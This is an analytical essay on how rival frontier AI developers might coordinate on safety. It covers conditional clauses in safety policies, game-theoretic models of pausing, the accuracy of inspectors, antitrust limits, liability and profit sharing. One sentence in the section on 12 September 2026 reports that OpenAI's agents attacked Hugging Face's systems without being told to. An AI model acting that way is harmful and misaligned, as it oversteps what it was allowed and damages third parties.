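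Han and colleagues also favour voluntary commitments because they leave developers free to take risks when the danger is low, though they again count only the developers' own payoffs. Their more useful finding is that a pledge without a penalty attracts cheats. They assume that a developer can tell when its partner has broken the agreement, but in AI training it often can't.

### The clauses developers have written

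Developers' safety policies already take account of what rivals do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much their models add to the risk that competitors' models already pose. A developer that does this might weaken its protections because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

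The current clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, applies when a rival releases a highly capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements, but only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

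The requirement to stay more protective than rivals would stop two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other. Suppose OpenAI does 100 days of testing and a rival with the same policy does 60. OpenAI could drop to 61, but the rival could not use the policy to justify going below 60. This is better than partial matching, which has no such floor. But the floor is only as high as the least careful rival sets it, and it depends on each developer measuring the other's testing accurately.

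The clause may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had previously committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This slightly overstates the change, because since October 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of those recommendations used to be unilateral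 commitments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

The version in force since July 2026 has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
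| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

The table omits the most dangerous situation, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that is a much weaker promise. The second commitment is also hard to trigger because it depends on every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41 per cent. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to become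 safe first. Simultaneous offers like those in Reischmann and Oechssler's experiment would avoid this deadlock.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI needs proof before lowering its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure what a rival is doing. Anthropic has no obligation to delay when it is unsure, because its promises to delay apply only if there is strong evidence. Since developers see little of one another's work, this difference could matter more than how demanding the promises sound. Anthropic keeps some protections whatever its rivals do, including those against chemical and biological weapons.

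### How one misreading spreads

A lapse clause protects each developer better from exploitation but makes the group's cooperation more fragile. Suppose four developers have paused, and each will resume if it sees any of the others building. Each checks its three rivals once per model generation, for a total of twelve observations. If each observation has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a paused rival is building, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22 per cent in one generation and 70 per cent over five.

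The developer that misreads its rival starts building. The others correctly see that it has broken the pause, so their own promises to pause lapse. Soon all four are building, although none intended to cheat and only one made a mistake. With only two developers, the chance of this happening within five generations would be 18 per cent.

A single auditor reporting to all four developers would need only four observations per generation. At the same error rate, the chance of a false alarm within five generations would fall from 70 to 33 per cent. The American sugar refiners heard the accused before responding, and then did no more than match the breach. Both habits would reduce the danger further.

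### Saturday 12 September 2026

The largest public test of whether rival developers would support one another's restraint took place in a single day. Amodei had concluded that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

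*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Within nine hours, the leaders of four rival developers had told the public and one another that they favoured a slower pace.

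None of these endorsements was a pledge to slow down by a specific amount. In the essay, Anthropic's only unconditional commitment was to admit embedded evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress would require coordination, some of it with government support. Amodei also set the condition that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which resembles a lapse clause.

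That night David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, people would know that this was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate.

Sacks's test is only half right. Slowing down alone would be good evidence that a developer is sincere, but refusing to do so would be little evidence that it is insincere, because at r = 0.12 even a sincere developer that was 70 per cent sure its rival would pause would do better to build.

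A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that a developer can stop valuable work without a promise from its rivals. But it followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, so it is weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a danger it hadn't yet experienced.

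### What followed the endorsements

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). He compared the partnerships to the aviation industry, where competitors have long cooperated on safety standards. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and promised to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

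By early December, the three companies were planning their standards body, and six developers had agreed to external audits under a voluntary accord with the White House. These steps would make a slowdown easier to check, but they don't limit how fast anyone may train. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised to publish concrete proposals for pacing "soon" and described pacing as a combination of collective action by developers and government intervention. It also argued, in a statement on working with Congress, that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

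The developers moved quickly on measures they could take alone or with little competitive disadvantage, but made those that could seriously weaken their competitive position conditional on what others did. Conditional cooperators would act this way, but so would companies that only want credit for restraint.

### Antitrust law as a limit on promises

In the United States, promises between competitors carry a legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause could look like an agreement to limit output because rivals would agree not to develop or release products.

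Danger to human life may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, because those risks fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

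The legal risk depends on the form of the promise. A developer that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry less risk than a pact but more than a unilateral pause, since one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Commitments, notification, checks and penalties would all help a pause last, but they are also evidence of an agreement. The threshold pledge protects its signatories best but is among the riskiest forms legally.

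Public offers can also raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled an antitrust case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. An offer to pause if rivals do has a similar structure, although its purpose is very different. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers.

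AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request safety rules and antitrust protection at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse".

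Many antitrust specialists also think an exemption is unnecessary. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose one but would welcome guidance from the agencies, which could perhaps write to companies in advance about whether a particular plan is acceptable. One warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objects to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, because they have no expertise in doing so and advocates of other social goals might soon demand the same treatment.

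The critics have a good case against a broad exemption, because the leading developers could use a pause to protect their own position as well as the public. But existing law leaves developers unsure what is allowed. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them only in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). Prompt guidance on a specific plan that includes an outside auditor and public terms would remove much of the uncertainty without allowing secret deals.

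Kitson describes a narrower bill, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would create a limited antitrust exemption for data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Developers could warn each other of dangers, but they would still need another legal basis for agreeing to slow down. Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

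## Inspection, law and shared stakes

Developers who sign a pledge still have to guess whether their rivals are keeping it, and they would gain as much as before by breaking it. Outside inspectors can make that guess more accurate, and laws, liability and shared profits can reduce the gain.

### What inspectors can tell a rival

In September 2026 Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators what Amodei calls "employee-like access". The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how Anthropic trains them. They had begun work by the end of November. Their access lets them see models that the company never releases.

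To decide whether to pause, a rival needs to learn only one thing from evaluators, which is whether Anthropic is keeping to an agreed limit. Details of how capable Anthropic's newest model is wouldn't help with that decision, and in a close race they could make the rival hurry. Evaluators could therefore publish only whether Anthropic is complying and keep the rest confidential. But they can't know what a company's leaders will decide next month, or vouch for work in places they can't enter.

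Rivals also have to learn the verdict. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems. The letter was about the public's interest, but secrecy is also a problem between developers, because a test result that only officials see can't raise one developer's confidence in another.

### How accurate does an inspector have to be?

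At r = 0.12, a developer should pause only if it is more than 81 per cent confident that its rival will. Suppose an inspector tells it, before it chooses, whether the rival is pausing, and is right with probability a in either case. If the developer's confidence was p beforehand, good news raises it to

pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

| Confidence before the good news | Inspector right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% | 95% |
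|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A developer that already leans towards trusting its rival can act on a fairly unreliable report, but one whose initial trust is 0.30 needs an inspector who is right more than 91 per cent of the time.

Without an inspector's report, a developer that starts at 0.70 builds, and the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent. With a report from an inspector who is right 90 per cent of the time, it pauses after good news and builds after bad news. Both developers then pause 63 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.4 per cent.

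At r = 0.20, the same inspector could make catastrophe more likely. Without the inspector's reports, the developer would pause, because the 0.70 chance that its rival pauses is above the threshold of 0.44. The 30 per cent chance that the rival builds makes the chance of catastrophe 6 per cent. With reports, the developer also builds after every false alarm, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 7.4 per cent. Its average payoff still improves, from −0.78 to −0.63, because it gets left behind less often.

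These figures understate the value of inspection because they leave out its effect on the rival's behaviour. At r = 0.12, a rival that knows the developer will act on the reports loses 0.20 on average by pausing and 0.99 by building. At r = 0.05, however, a selfish developer will not pause in a single round regardless of the report, so inspection helps only by making later retaliation more accurate.

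The calculation also assumes an honest inspector. Karpf doubts that evaluators will stay independent when they work among much better-paid Anthropic staff whose jobs they could apply for, and likens the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Bank supervisors, the precedent that Amodei cites, are backed by law. Even a moderately lenient inspector, who always clears a pausing rival but also clears 60 per cent of builders, would raise a developer's confidence from 0.70 to only 0.80, just short of what it needs at r = 0.12. Paying evaluators from a common fund and barring them from joining the inspected company for some years would help. Anthropic could still withdraw their access, though rivals would probably notice and draw their own conclusions.

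Developers can also test one another's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with released models in the summer of 2025. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, so a clean result from one is more convincing than one from an auditor the developer pays, but an accusation is less convincing. Two companies that test each other repeatedly might still learn to go easy on each other. Few would give a rival an unreleased model, so mutual testing can't replace evaluators who work inside the company.

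### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

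In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter definitions, but the gap is real, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality.

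The accord lets developers observe more about one another, but it does little about partial matching. If each company writes its own minimum standards, it can set them slightly below its rivals' and lower them again next year. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and those meetings could produce a common minimum.

### A minimum that doesn't move

The two developers described earlier each do 90 per cent of the testing their rival did last time. If the law requires at least 60 days of testing per release, testing falls from 100 days to 90, then 81, 73 and 66, and stops at 60 on the fifth step. The minimum has to be a fixed amount, because a minimum set at nine-tenths of normal industry practice would fall whenever the industry tested less.

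Unlike a promise or an inspector, a legal penalty can also make trust unnecessary. In the two-developer example, building beats pausing by at most 1 − r, whatever the rival does. An expected penalty of 1 for building therefore makes pausing the better choice at any r, even for a developer that is sure its rival will race or thinks the danger is tiny. If regulators catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to be 2.

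California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their test results, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress for much more in November. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and training. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants limits on the pace of progress across the industry, and a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors.

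Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. The company is thus willing to wait alone for about a fifth as long as it wants everyone to wait. Amodei also describes Anthropic's unilateral steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them to last.

A power to block training would work even on developers that expect a race, but only if the regulator could use it in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which the testing agency could not block a release and developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Under such a framework, an agency that finished 70 per cent of its tests on time would let the other 30 per cent of models through unchecked, and these might well be the most complicated ones.

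### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can lower safety if it applies to the wrong company. In the paper's model, a general-purpose developer first invests in an AI system's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, then improves both, and the two companies share the revenue.

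The rule backfires in a simple example. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns 1, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer moves first and can predict the specialist's response.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
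| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the final product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second case, the developer adds no safety because it knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway. Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the minimum is no higher than the safety the companies would have chosen without it, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone. They also find that a strong enough rule for both companies makes both better off, as in the last row, because each would like to add more safety if the other did too.

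A weak rule backfires only if a developer thinks ahead, while the benefits in the last row just require companies to obey. Bounded rationality should therefore make weak rules less harmful without making strong rules less useful. Amodei's proposals also avoid this problem because they apply directly to frontier developers.

### Who writes the rules, and who escapes them?

The most common objection to such laws is regulatory capture. Sacks also made this charge against the November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Karpf notes that Amodei would require everyone to do what Anthropic already does. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

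Bueno de Mesquita says in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company in a race has an honest reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a company that wanted to keep out competitors would also ask for rules, so the details of the request are better evidence of its motives than the request alone, which shows little. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply to remain liable for harm. A company seeking protection would probably not request either.

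The effect of the waiting period depends on how the law is worded. If the law applied it to any model that advanced the industry's frontier, it would slow the leading company most and let others catch up. If it applied to any model much better than the same company's last one, every company would wait equally and the leader would keep its lead. Congress should choose between these versions with advice from people who don't work for the leader.

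The other main objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with controls on chip exports, a ban on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft. How much extra time these measures must provide depends on the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every wait delayed American developers by its full length and Chinese developers never waited, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead in two model generations, while 60-day waits would use up a twelve-month lead in six. The actual delay should be shorter, since researchers can keep using older models while they wait.

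So domestic rules can probably come first, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests, but they won't be enough on their own for long. They might also make an international agreement easier to reach, because a foreign government can more readily check whether a law exists than whether a chief executive is sincere.

### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability leaves the decision to developers but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Sacks prefers it to a system of official approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In the European Union, strict product liability rules, which don't require victims to prove carelessness, take effect on 9 December 2026.

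Liability doesn't work as a deterrent to the worst accidents. Suppose a developer whose AI causes a catastrophe must pay an extra amount T. At r = 0.05, building alone is worth 0.5 − 0.05T, so liability deters it only if T is more than 10. The developer already loses 9 from the catastrophe itself, and a ruined company couldn't pay 10 more. Compulsory insurance would collect some of the money beforehand. The T needed also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If it thought r was 0.02, T would have to be more than 40.

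Smaller accidents are a better fit because companies survive them, pay for them and learn from them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing for liability alongside regulation, with companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. If courts judged reasonable care by what most developers do, partial matching would lower the legal standard as well, but courts don't have to judge it that way. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that most tugs did without, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind.

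### Sharing the prize

Profit sharing works on the other side of the calculation. Let the winner of a successful race pay the loser a share t of the 1 that it gains. The winner then ends with 1 − t and the loser with −(1 − t), and the confidence threshold becomes

(1 − t)(1 − r)/(9r).

| Share of the prize paid to the loser | r = 0.05 | r = 0.12 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never pauses | 0.81 | 0.44 |
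| 25% | Never pauses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 50% | Never pauses | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Sharing the gains from winning reduces both what a developer gains by exploiting a cautious rival and what it loses by being exploited. It also narrows the gap between winner and loser, which people resent as unfair. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it would already gain a little if Anthropic won. But contracts can share money more easily than power or fame, and a developer that expects to win won't want to sign. The best time to agree is before anyone knows who will lead, though courts might still see the agreement as a cartel.

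Developers that merge share all their gains and losses. In the two-developer example, a single owner of both would always pause, because whatever one developer wins, the other loses. A merger also helps the remaining developers by leaving them with fewer rivals to trust. At r = 0.20, going from three rivals to two lowers the confidence a developer needs in each from about 75 to about 65 per cent.

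### Do more developers make the race more dangerous?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first but leaves less for safety. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed.

A much simpler game gives the same result. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total effort put into speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its own effort that it put into speed. Success adds 1 to the winner's payoff, and a catastrophe subtracts 9 from every developer's payoff. With n identical developers, each puts (n − 1)/(11n − 1) of its effort into speed.

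| Developers | Effort put into speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Average payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.25 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 7.0% | −0.40 | −0.63 |

With three or more developers, each expects to lose by racing but would lose more by dropping out, because the others' AI would still endanger it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in market size.

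The link between more firms and less safety doesn't depend on firms being fully rational. Suppose each developer in the simple game expects every rival to put half its effort into speed. Its best reply is to put 22 per cent of its own effort into speed against one rival and 25 per cent against three. More rivals still mean more haste, but the danger is several times higher than in equilibrium because each developer expects its rivals to race harder than they do. Overconfident firms would also race above the cutoff, though they would expect to gain from it.

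Commitments require more of a rival. If one of two developers in the simple game cuts its effort on speed from 4.8 to 2 per cent, the other's best reply is to cut its own to 3.3 per cent. To do so, it has to notice the change, believe it will last and work out how to respond. A cautious government project, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider, would influence private firms in the same way and fail for the same reasons.

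Their result on resources is the most fragile. Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but whether it makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the cutoff the market is on. Nobody knows where the cutoff is for real developers, and an overconfident firm might spend the extra money on speed on either side of it. The result is therefore a poor basis for subsidies, or for limits on computing power that aim only to slow firms down.

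Mergers are probably less beneficial than this evidence suggests. A merged company has fewer rivals to fear, but nobody outside it has the knowledge to challenge its estimate of the danger, and its customers have fewer alternatives.

### Beliefs, goodwill and restraint

| Mechanism | Partial matching | Mistakes | Misjudged beliefs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Exposes shortfalls but doesn't stop them | A false alarm can end a pause | Corrects beliefs about conduct, though not about intentions | Shows whether everyone is bearing the cost |
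| Legal minimum | Stops the slide at a fixed level | Penalties can fit the offence, but regulators also err | Works even between developers that distrust each other | Rivals may suspect that the leader wrote it |
| Liability | Weakens if courts follow industry custom | Punishes only mistakes that cause harm | Fails if developers underestimate the danger | Whoever causes the harm pays |
| Profit sharing | Makes falling short less profitable | Softens the loss from a rival's slip | Lowers the confidence that each needs | Narrows the gap between winner and loser |
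| Merger | Leaves fewer rivals to undercut | Makes one company's errors matter more | Ends doubt between the merged companies | The owners must agree on what each company is worth |

Of these mechanisms, inspection depends most on what developers believe, and a law with adequate penalties depends least. None needs much goodwill once it is running, but they differ in how much they need at the start. A developer can admit inspectors without the others' agreement. Profit sharing and mergers need the consent of everyone involved, including any developer that expects to win, while a law can bind developers that object.

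Inspection also leaves punishment to rivals, who may overreact to a bad report or use it as an excuse to race. Regulators and courts have no market share to gain from a harsh penalty, which removes one motive for antisocial punishment, though political pressure could create another. Inspectors help regulators deter breaches with smaller fines. If embedded evaluators raised the share of breaches that regulators catch from 50 to 90 per cent, the fine needed to make pausing the better choice at any r would fall from 2 to about 1.1.
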